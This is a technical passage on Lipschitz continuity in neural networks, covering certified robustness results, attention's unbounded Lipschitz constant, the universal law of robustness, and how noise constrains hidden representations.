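Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion parameters. They keep each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by the exponential of a small update. Because the updates are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are enough, and once per pass through the data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. To mix information between neighbouring pixels, LipNeXt shifts some of the channels by one position. This is less restrictive than it seems, because the paper proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The activation function takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged.

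The table gives ordinary and certified accuracy, in per cent. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes.

| Dataset | Parameters | Ordinary | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
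| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

A radius of 0.14 allows one pixel value to change by 36 brightness levels. On the full ImageNet benchmark, the largest model had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at this radius. A separate model trained for radius 1 had an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. The best earlier 1-Lipschitz model in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1.

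Lipschitz certification has improved, but randomized smoothing had already certified more ImageNet images at a larger radius in 2019 (49% at radius 0.5). Lipschitz certificates require far less computation and have no sampling error, but they are still subject to rounding error. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, and Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of its constant therefore depends on rounding throughout the training pipeline.

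It is less clear how much scale will help. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers lowered it slightly, from 26.9% to 26.8%. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, the 256-million-parameter model had higher ordinary accuracy than the 64-million-parameter model, but its certified accuracy at the largest radius was lower (43.3% versus 45.9%). More data helps, though slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

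### Attention has no global constant

None of these networks uses attention, which gives each position in a transformer a weighted average of vectors computed from all the positions. The softmax function turns inner products between positions into the weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this layer has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each position holds a single number. Position i gives position j a weight proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), for some non-zero constant a, and its output is the weighted average of the x's. If xᵢ = 0, all N weights are equal, and the output is the plain mean. The derivative of that output with respect to xᵢ is then

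a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The variance appears because raising xᵢ slightly shifts weight towards the larger values if a is positive, and this shift changes the output more when the values are far apart. With a = 1, the derivative is 67 for the values 0, 10 and −10, and about 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. Spreading the other values further increases the derivative without limit, so no single L covers all inputs.

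The proof needs inputs of unlimited size. On any bounded set of inputs, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on the size of the set. Luo and colleagues collect several such local bounds. One, from Castin and co-workers, covers all sequences of n positions whose combined vector has length at most R. For large R, this bound grows in proportion to R²√n, so doubling R quadruples it. Another, from Yudin and co-workers, depends on the attention weights. Its largest term vanishes if every position puts all its weight on a single other position, because softmax then barely responds to small changes.

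Standard transformers keep attention's inputs bounded with layer normalisation, which rescales each position's vector to a fixed size. But the rescaling magnifies differences between vectors whose entries are nearly equal, and this magnification grows without limit as the spread of the entries approaches zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the magnification finite but possibly very large.

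Another option is to change the attention formula. Kim and colleagues replace the inner product of queries and keys with their negative squared distance, and use the same matrix to compute both. The resulting layer has a global Lipschitz constant, but their upper bound on it still grows with the sequence length N, roughly as √N · log N in the Euclidean norm.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

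Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to enforce a Lipschitz bound on a whole language model throughout training. They measured distance by taking the root-mean-square change in each token's vector and using the largest value across all positions.

Their design replaces the usual residual sum x + φ(x) with a weighted average of x and φ(x), which is 1-Lipschitz whenever φ is. They divide attention's inner products by the dimension d instead of the usual √d, and multiply the layer's output by 1/3. This makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs have size at most 1. They also remove layer normalisation and divide the activation function by its maximum slope, about 1.13.

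The training procedure limits the operator norm of each weight matrix after every step. The paper uses spectral normalisation and a new method, the spectral soft cap, which applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all the singular values of the matrix (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. The soft cap works with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum operator norm, and the paper proves that a suitable α always cancels the growth an update can cause.

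Computing the bound takes two passes. The first bounds how large the activations can become at each layer. The second uses those limits to bound each attention layer's Lipschitz constant and combines the constants through the network.

A model with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60% of held-out characters correctly. Its loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a standard baseline, although the researchers note that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. They had to let the weight norms rise to about 2 to reach this result.

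On internet text, models with smaller Lipschitz bounds were less accurate than those with larger ones. These models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so their accuracies are not comparable with the Shakespeare figure.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
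| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation, four times the training text | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate. If the two highest scores differ by 10, the certified radius is about 10⁻²⁶³, far smaller than the double-precision rounding error of around 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers near 1.

The figure of 10²⁶⁴ is so large because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer at once. Larger weights raise the limit on the activations, larger activations raise the bound on attention, and the factors multiply across layers. The figure also doesn't measure how the model behaves. If no two of the model's outputs ever differ by more than 1,000, it could stretch a distance by a factor of 10²⁶⁴ only over steps shorter than 10⁻²⁶¹.

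Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the model operates far from this worst case. That is plausible, but small activations do not imply a small Lipschitz constant. For example, sin(1,000,000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its Lipschitz constant is a million. The norm of the model's Jacobian on real text would be better evidence about its local sensitivity.

Even so, constraining the weights stabilized training of the modified architecture, which diverged without the constraint. Of two simple image classifiers with the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. For now, Lipschitz transformers are mainly useful for stable training. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no Lipschitz transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image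 models.

### The universal law of robustness

Part of the difficulty of being both accurate and smooth may come from the number of parameters. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters trained on n examples, each with d input numbers. If the model fits the training labels more closely than their noise level, its Lipschitz constant is, up to constants and logarithms, at least

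√(nd / p).

About n parameters are normally enough to fit n labels, but keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. About nd might suffice because the network could place a gentle bump of the right height at each training example, and each bump's centre takes d numbers to specify.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The labels must contain noise, so that the input does not fully determine them. The model's parameters must be bounded, and a small change in them must produce a limited change in the function, although these limits affect the result only logarithmically. Finally, the inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies **isoperimetry**, or from a mixture of not too many such distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d, where d is the input dimension.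 The uniform distribution on the unit sphere has this property.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, which makes an L-Lipschitz function almost constant over the inputs. If the function is chosen before seeing the data, it therefore matches the noise in n labels with a probability of only about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law L ≳ √(nd/p).

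MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. With inputs scaled to length 1, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters that fits noisy labels. The minimum falls to about 7 with a million parameters and to 1 with 47 million. These figures show only how the minimum scales, because the formula leaves out the theorem's constants and logarithms. Real images also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. If the effective dimension of MNIST were 20, a constant near 1 would require about 1.2 million parameters.

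For ImageNet at its usual resolution, nd is about 2 × 10¹¹, a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt model. Hu and colleagues note that 1-Lipschitz networks often fail to fit even CIFAR-100, as would be expected if they were too small. But the law does not establish that size is the cause. It applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels, so it does not rule out a small, smooth network that learns the true pattern without fitting the noise. The law also gives only a minimum size. A larger network may still not be smooth, because ordinary training does not select the smoothest function that fits the data.

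## Why a smooth output does not bound the hidden layers

It is tempting to argue from a network's output back to its hidden layers:

1. The output is the readout applied to the hidden representation, f(x) = g(h(x)).
2. A small change to the input x moves the output only a little.
3. Therefore, the same change moves the hidden representation h(x) only a little.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, because the readout g can turn a large difference between representations into a small difference between outputs. Readouts add, subtract and discard activations, so large changes in the hidden layers can cancel or disappear. To be valid, the argument needs the further premise that g never shrinks differences in this way, which a Lipschitz bound on the output does not guarantee.

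### Two hidden layers with the same output

Take one input number x, two hidden units and the readout y = h₁ − h₂. Let the hidden layer be

h(x) = (1000x, 999x).

If a network has two hidden units, 1000x and 999x, and outputs their difference, the output is x and the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. But raising x by 1 moves the hidden representation by √(1000² + 999²), or about 1,413.5.

The large hidden Lipschitz constant comes only from the scale of the activations. At x = 1 the representation has length 1,413.5. Raising x by 1% moves it by 14.1, which is 1% of its length, and the output also rises by 1%. Dividing both activations by 1,413.5 and multiplying the readout weights by the same number gives the same function with a hidden Lipschitz constant of 1.

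Now keep the readout y = h₁ − h₂ but change the hidden layer to

h(x) = (x + sin 1000x, sin 1000x).

The output is again x, because the sines cancel. Between x = 0.00157 and x = 0.00471, the sine falls from 1 to −1, so the representation goes from about (1, 1) to about (−1, −1). An input change of about 0.003 reverses the representation's direction and moves it by about 2.8, twice its length, while the output changes by only about 0.003.

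Rescaling does not remove this swing, because it shrinks the swing and the vector by the same factor. Dividing each hidden Lipschitz constant by the root-mean-square length of the representation, with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, puts the two networks on the same scale. The ratio is about 1.7 for the first network and about 1,200 for the sine network.

A ReLU network can approximate the sine with a zigzag of straight segments. A bound on the output does not rule out this function, though training is unlikely to produce it.

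### Repairing the argument with a lower bound

Suppose that some number m > 0 satisfies

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≥ m · ‖a − b‖

for all reachable representations a and b, meaning those that some input produces. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and put a = h(x) and b = h(x′). Then

m · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Dividing by m shows that h is Lipschitz with constant at most L/m.

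In the network with h = (1000x, 999x), two inputs that are 1 apart have outputs 1 apart and representations 1,413.5 apart. So m = 1/1,413.5, and L/m is 1,413.5, which equals the hidden constant. Here m is above zero only because it is restricted to reachable representations. Over the whole plane it would be zero, because the readout gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same output, but no input produces (1, 1).

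The sine network has almost the same m, about 1/1,415, although its hidden layer is far less stable relative to the typical length of its representations. L/m bounds the raw distance, so assessing relative stability also requires dividing by that length.

For some layers, m has a known lower bound. For a linear readout that sends no direction to zero, m is at least the matrix's smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which it stretches any vector. For a residual layer x + φ(x), where φ has Lipschitz constant α < 1, m is at least 1 − α, because φ can cancel at most a fraction α of the difference between two inputs. *Quantum Orthogonal Separable Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) gives a short proof of this bound and shows that such a layer is invertible. Designers of generative models called flows use the condition α < 1 to build invertible residual networks, as Luo and colleagues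 describe.

Lower bounds multiply from layer to layer, just as upper bounds do. With α = 0.5, the guaranteed lower bound m for twenty residual layers is only 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The hidden constant could be about a million times L, even though the readout loses no information.

A ReLU layer needs extra units to have a positive lower Lipschitz bound m over all inputs. In a layer without biases, a unit that is on for x is off for −x. The units on for x and the units on for −x must each determine the input, so the layer needs at least twice as many units as input dimensions. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves a positive lower bound for any such layer that maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs. That bound shrinks as the number of units grows, but *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025) proves one that does not.

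The simplest case is the layer that maps x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). It preserves the distance between any two numbers with the same sign. But 1 and −1, which are 2 apart, go to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are only √2 apart. So m is 1/√2, even though the layer preserves the length of any small enough step from a nonzero point.

### Why the lower bound is often zero

If two different reachable representations produce the same output, m is zero and the repaired argument gives no bound. This happens in the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The inputs (3, −3) and (3, 3) have hidden representations (0, 6) and (6, 0), but both produce the output 6.

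One common cause is that a network has few outputs. If the reachable representations fill a region with more dimensions than there are outputs, no continuous readout can keep them all distinct. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) compares these dimensions for language models answering four-option questions. The normalised final hidden state can move in 2,047 to 4,095 independent directions, depending on the model, but to first order the scores of the four answers depend on at most four of them.

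Reading only the predicted class is even worse, because the class is constant over whole regions of the hidden layer, so m is zero whenever two inputs with different representations receive the same label. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, different prompts produce different hidden states. The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion two-token prompts but only 50,257 top predictions. Many prompts must therefore share a top prediction while having different hidden states.

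A large number of outputs does not guarantee a useful m either. The smallest version of GPT-2 maps a final state of 768 dimensions to 50,257 scores, which is more than enough to preserve every direction. Yet *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the singular values of the unembedding, the matrix that produces these scores, drop sharply to near zero after about the 755th, so the last dozen or so directions barely affect the scores directly. The paper also found neurons with large weights that write almost exclusively to these directions. These neurons can still influence the output indirectly, because the final normalisation divides the whole state by its size, so a large component in one of these directions shrinks all the other components.

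*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes work by Cancedda, who defined a "dark space" from the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. The hidden state at the first token of a text lies almost entirely in this space. That token serves as an attention sink, a position where attention heads can place spare weight, without distorting the output scores. So a direction that has little effect on the unembedding's output may still matter to earlier attention layers, and which directions have little effect depends on where in the network the readout begins.

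### The answer depends on how one measures the output

How much a change in a hidden state appears to affect the output depends on whether one measures scores or probabilities. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final hidden state of ten language models along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values of the unembedding matrix. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much as the random changes did.

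The distance between two score vectors counts every token equally, while the probabilities depend mostly on differences among the scores of the few plausible tokens. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" each a probability of one half. Raising one score by ε and lowering the other by ε changes the prediction. The same change to two very improbable tokens moves the score vector just as far but hardly affects the prediction. Xu found that the weakly read directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. The effect was uneven, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

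A change in a hidden layer can therefore seem negligible by one measure of the output and important by another, so the repaired argument must use the same measure for m and L.

The same issue arises when comparing two models instead of two inputs to one model. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models that compute each label's score as the inner product of the input's final representation and a vector for that label. If two such models assign identical probabilities on every input, and each model's label vectors span its representation space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final representations into the other's.

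Two models can output nearly identical probabilities even when their internal representations have almost no linear relationship. In one experiment, researchers built pairs of models whose representations form one cluster per label, arranged in a different order in each model. They then lengthened the label vectors while keeping the representations fixed. This made both models almost certain of the same labels, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between probability distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates the two sets of representations, never rose above 0.001.

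Two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 showed a milder version of this reordering. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, so equally good models can differ internally. However, their outputs were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was 1.13.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proves a bound on the gap between the two models' representations by measuring the distance between their scores. The representation gap is at most the score gap divided by a smallest singular value of the readout, up to a factor that depends on the numbers of labels and dimensions. This bound has the same form as L/m.

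The paper also derives a bound from KL divergence, but it is too weak for practical use. If no label has a probability below τ, the squared gap in scores is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

The difference appears in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. One experiment used synthetic pictures of birds, each with a species label and one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities predicted the species as well as the teacher. But linear classifiers could recover the attributes from these students' representations only slightly more often than chance (about 3%). When students were trained to match the teacher's scores instead, attribute accuracy was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

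### Changing the coordinates of a hidden layer

For any invertible map T on the hidden layer,

g(h(x)) = (g ∘ T⁻¹)(T(h(x))).

Applying T to the representation and undoing it in the readout changes the hidden vectors but not the outputs. If T multiplies by 1,000, the hidden Lipschitz constant grows by a factor of 1,000 and m shrinks by the same factor, while L stays the same. So no theorem that assumes only a value of L can give an upper bound on the hidden constant.

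The architecture determines which maps T a change of weights can carry out. In a linear network, T can be any invertible matrix Q, because replacing the first weight matrix W₁ with QW₁ and the second, W₂, with W₂Q⁻¹ applies Q to the hidden layer without changing the output. For example, the network with h = (1000x, 999x) can be made from one with h = (x, 0) and the readout y = h₁. If Q has rows (1000, 1) and (999, 1), it turns (x, 0) into (1000x, 999x), and the new readout is y = h₁ − h₂. No matrix turns (x, 0) into the sine network's hidden layer, because the sine is not a linear function of x, so a change of units explains the first network but not the sine network.

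With ReLU units, fewer changes are possible. The two standard ones are the reordering and rescaling of units described earlier, according to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021). The scaling factor must be positive, because ReLU treats positive and negative values differently. Transformers allow a wider range of changes, which Li and Shen (2026) derive part by part in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. The table combines their list with examples from *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025).

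| Part of the network | Change to the hidden activations | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Any invertible matrix Q | Q⁻¹ in the next matrix |
| ReLU layer | Reordering units; multiplying each by its own positive number | The reverse change to the outgoing weights |
| Tanh layer | Reordering units; flipping signs | The reverse change to the outgoing weights |
| Queries of an attention head | Any invertible matrix M | The inverse transpose of M, applied to the keys |
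| Values of an attention head | Any invertible matrix M | M⁻¹ in the head's output matrix |
| Residual stream | One rotation or reflection and one overall scale, shared by all layers | Changes to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream |

The last row applies to transformers with RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotations preserve distances, and a common scale changes all distances by the same factor, so none of the changes in that row can remove the instability if a small input change moves the residual stream by half its length. Inside an attention head, however, M can stretch one direction of the queries a thousandfold while leaving the others unchanged, although some methods of encoding token positions restrict the choice of M.

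*QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to rotate the activations of language models, which removes outliers (unusually large values in a few coordinates) so that the models can run with 4-bit numbers. Before rounding, the rotated model computes the same function as the original. For interpretability, the same freedom means that a unit's index has no meaning of its own. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) points out that methods that list the most important "knowledge neurons" by number give different lists when the units are reordered, even though the model still computes the same function.

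Neuroscientists face a similar problem with representational drift, in which the responses of individual neurons keep changing while an animal's behaviour stays the same. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan note in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) that a rotation can completely reorganise what single neurons respond to without changing the similarity matrix or the behaviour. Changes in directions that the task does not use also leave behaviour unchanged. Using both kinds of change, Braun and colleagues could arrange a linear network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly.

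It is not fully known whether such lists of symmetries are complete. Zhao and colleagues report that reordering and sign flips account for all the redundancy in tanh networks under certain conditions. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries. For instance, units that compute ReLU(0·x + 0) and ReLU(0·x − 1) both always return zero, but no rescaling turns one into the other. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits earlier work with a complete description of the symmetries of two-layer ReLU networks.

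Even with a complete list, the original argument would fail. Two networks computing the same function would have the same hidden layers up to known changes of coordinates, but those layers could still oscillate like the sine network's.

### Bounding every layer separately

A bound on each layer does bound the hidden representations. The first l layers form a network of their own, whose output is the hidden representation h_l. The product bound for that network is

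Lip(h_l) ≤ L_l × … × L₂ × L₁,

where each factor is the Lipschitz constant of one layer. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, lists this rule along with similar ones for adding and concatenating functions, which extend it to networks with branches.

A certificate that uses the product bound also bounds every hidden layer, because the product of the first l factors bounds layer l. For h = (1000x, 999x), the factors are 1,413.5 and √2, so the large hidden constant is visible even though the network's true constant is 1. A single LipSDP bound on the whole network would not reveal it, though one could run LipSDP on the first l layers alone.

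A hidden layer with a small Lipschitz constant can still change greatly relative to its own size. Dividing the sine network's hidden layer by 1,415 lowers its constant to 1, but the representation still reverses direction when the input changes by 0.003. The readout must then multiply by 1,415 to restore the output.

Limiting the readout's Lipschitz constant to 1 as well rules this out. Such a readout cannot magnify differences, so two inputs whose outputs are 2 apart must have representations at least 2 apart. If the hidden layer also has a constant of at most 1, an input change of 0.003 moves the representation by at most 0.003, which is tiny compared with a distance of 2. In a network made entirely of 1-Lipschitz layers, the hidden layers are therefore stable relative to the spread of their representations, provided that the outputs are also well spread. This guarantee does not cover networks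 whose outputs are nearly constant.

### A stable representation can still have an unstable output

The converse argument, from a stable hidden layer to a stable output, needs a different premise. The product bound gives

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(h) · ‖x − x′‖,

so the readout must have a modest upper bound on its stretching. If h(x) = x and g(h) = sin 1000h, the hidden layer moves exactly as far as the input, but an input change of 0.003 can swing the output from 1 to −1. The readout need not oscillate either. When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened their label vectors from 3 to 18, the scores became six times as sensitive to the input while the representations stayed fixed.

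A steep readout also makes a network sensitive to disturbances of its units. In the network with h = (1000x, 999x), a 1% change to the input at x = 1 moves the hidden vector by 14.1 and changes the output by 1%. Raising the first hidden unit by 10 and lowering the second by 10 moves the hidden vector the same distance, but the output rises from 1 to 21. No change to the input could produce this hidden vector, so the network's Lipschitz constant of 1 does not bound the effect of the disturbance.

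The size of an error in the hidden layer can therefore be a poor guide to how much it matters. Xu tested this on weights by removing directions from the unembedding. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values changed the scores less than removing random ones, but increased the loss more. Replacing a hidden vector with a close approximation, such as a sparse reconstruction, can also increase the loss if the small error lies in a direction that separates the leading candidates.

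## Which kinds of noise constrain a representation

In a linear network, robustness to input noise places almost no constraint on the hidden representation, while robustness to weight noise can determine it up to a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues prove both results for networks with two layers of weights, which are simple enough that one can write down every optimal setting of the weights for a task.

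### Four classes of optimal solution

The network computes W₂W₁x, with hidden representation W₁x and readout W₂. If the columns of X are the training inputs, then the matrix of hidden representations is H = W₁X and their similarity matrix is HᵀH.

Training minimises the mean squared error on the training data. A solution is optimal if its error is as low as any linear map can achieve. When the hidden layer has at least as many units as the input or the output, whichever is smaller, every local minimum is optimal. Usually infinitely many pairs of matrices are optimal, because the readout can undo an invertible change to the hidden layer.

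Braun and colleagues describe the whole set of optimal solutions and identify three special classes within it. A network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output illustrates how the classes differ. Its incoming weights are a and b, and its outgoing weight is c. The only training input is (2, 0) and its target is 2. The output is 2ac, so every optimal solution has ac = 1. The weight b does not affect the training error because the second input is zero. In the table, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

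| Class | What it minimises besides the training error | Weights in the example | Squared hidden activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | ac = 1, any b | any positive number |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | ac = 1, b = 0 | any positive number |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | a = 0.71, c = 1.41, any b | 2 |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | a = c = 1, b = 0 | 4 |

(In the last two rows, a and c can also both be negative.)

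With one training input, the similarity matrix has a single entry, the squared activation. Both minimum-norm classes determine that entry, though they give it different values, and the other two classes do not. For any training set, too, only the minimum-norm classes determine the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues call a representation **task-specific** if the training data determine its similarity matrix, and **task-agnostic** if the matrix also depends on the choice of weights.

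They illustrate this with 16 items. Each item has a random vector as its input and a target that records its place in a hierarchy (a pea, for example, is alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on). In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar representations. The minimum-weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with accidental similarities between the random input vectors. The two classes of solution are the same, up to an overall scale, if the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. The elephant-shaped representation mentioned earlier also solves this task, but its similarity matrix does not reflect the hierarchy at all.

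### Input noise depends only on the product

Suppose that we add noise ξ to the input, with independent entries of mean zero and variance σ². The error in the output becomes

W₂W₁(x + ξ) − y = (W₂W₁x − y) + W₂W₁ξ.

The first term is the error without noise. When we square the sum and average over the noise, the cross term vanishes because ξ has mean zero. Each entry of W₂W₁ multiplies an independent noise value, so the noise adds σ²‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected squared error.

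This loss depends only on the product of the two matrices, W₂W₁. The least-squares solutions minimise it, and they allow almost any hidden representation that retains the information the task needs. If the training inputs span the whole input space, every optimal solution has the same product, so all are equally robust to input noise.

When the training inputs do not span the input space, input noise penalises some solutions. In the example above, it penalises any b other than zero, because noise in the second input would then reach the output. But a wider hidden layer can still respond strongly to the second input, as long as the readout cancels the response. We can therefore infer little about the hidden layer from the output's stability under input noise, even among optimal linear networks.

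Error on new data does not constrain the hidden layer either, because it depends only on W₂W₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

### Weight noise depends on each factor

Now add independent noise Ξ₁ to the first matrix and Ξ₂ to the second. The output is

(W₂ + Ξ₂)(W₁ + Ξ₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂W₁x + Ξ₂Ξ₁x.

The readout W₂ multiplies the noise from the first layer, and the hidden representation W₁x multiplies the noise in the readout. If the noise variances are σ₁² and σ₂² and the network has N outputs, the expected squared error, summed over the training inputs, rises by

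σ₁²‖X‖² · ‖W₂‖² + σ₂²N · ‖W₁X‖² + a constant.

The constant comes from Ξ₂Ξ₁x and depends on the width of the hidden layer but not on the weights. Large readout weights and large hidden activations both increase the sum, so a network can't reduce it by making one layer's weights tiny and the other's huge. With suitably scaled variances, the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise exactly this sum. Other variances only multiply the similarity matrix by a scalar.

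The smallest possible case has one weight per layer, with w₁w₂ = 1, an input of 1 and noise of variance σ² in each weight. The output is

(w₂ + ε₂)(w₁ + ε₁) = 1 + w₂ε₁ + w₁ε₂ + ε₁ε₂,

so the expected squared error is σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴. The table gives the leading cost in units of σ². It also includes noise added directly to the hidden unit, which the theorems do not cover.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Input noise | Weight noise | Noise in the hidden unit |
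|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 0.01 |
| (100, 0.01) | 1 | 10,000.0001 | 0.0001 |

With σ = 0.1, weight noise typically shifts the first network's output by 0.14 and the third's by 10, when the correct answer is 1. Since w₁² + w₂² equals (w₁ − w₂)² + 2, the error from the noise is lowest when both weights are 1 or both are −1. The networks with these two weight settings have opposite hidden activations but the same similarity matrix.

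Noise in the hidden unit favours the opposite extreme. It is multiplied by w₂ before it reaches the output, so the most robust network has the smallest w₂ and the largest activations. Without a limit on the size of the activations, there is no best solution, because w₂ can always be made smaller.

Weight noise also constrains the angles between representations. Suppose the task is to copy two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to the output. If W₁ and W₂ are both the identity, the hidden representations are perpendicular and the penalty ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² is 4. Another network also copies the inputs exactly, but represents them as (1, 0) and (3, 1), which have a cosine of 0.95. Its readout subtracts three times the second unit from the first, and its penalty is 22. Rotating the first network's hidden layer leaves the penalty at 4.

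In general, let Ŷ be the network's outputs on the training data and write it as MNOᵀ, where N is a diagonal matrix of positive singular values and M and O have perpendicular columns of length 1. Braun and colleagues show that the minimum-representation-norm solutions are

H = R√N Oᵀ and W₂ = M√N Rᵀ,

where R can be any matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. Each layer contributes the square root of every singular value. R cancels in the similarity matrix, leaving HᵀH = ONOᵀ. This is the matrix square root of ŶᵀŶ, the similarity matrix of the outputs, so the hidden layer has to organise the training inputs much as the outputs do.

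Robustness to weight noise does not imply robustness to input noise. In the first example, the second input is always zero during training, so b can be 1,000 in a minimum-representation-norm solution. Tiny noise in that input would then ruin the output.

The result also depends on the noise having the same variance for every weight in a layer. Rounding to a floating-point format does not meet this condition, because its errors are roughly proportional to the size of each weight. In the one-weight-per-layer network, proportional noise multiplies the correct output by (1 + η₁)(1 + η₂) whatever the two weights are, so it does not favour (1, 1) over (100, 0.01).

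Weak noise also constrains the representation only weakly. With σ = 0.001, the network with weights (10, 0.1) has a typical output error of only 0.01, which might be acceptable. The theorem fixes the similarity matrix only at the exact minimum of the expected loss, so networks close to the minimum may have a different one. Nielsen and colleagues constructed classifiers that showed a similar gap between exact and near agreement.

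### Whether ordinary training supplies this pressure

The theorems compare solutions but do not establish which one training will find. One influence is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small, random batch of examples at a time. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) approximates SGD's effect as a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss for individual examples.

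In the network with one weight per layer, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁. The penalty is therefore proportional to w₁² + w₂², as is the leading-order increase in loss from weight noise. The penalty affects optimal solutions only if the labels are noisy, because otherwise every example's gradient is zero at those solutions.

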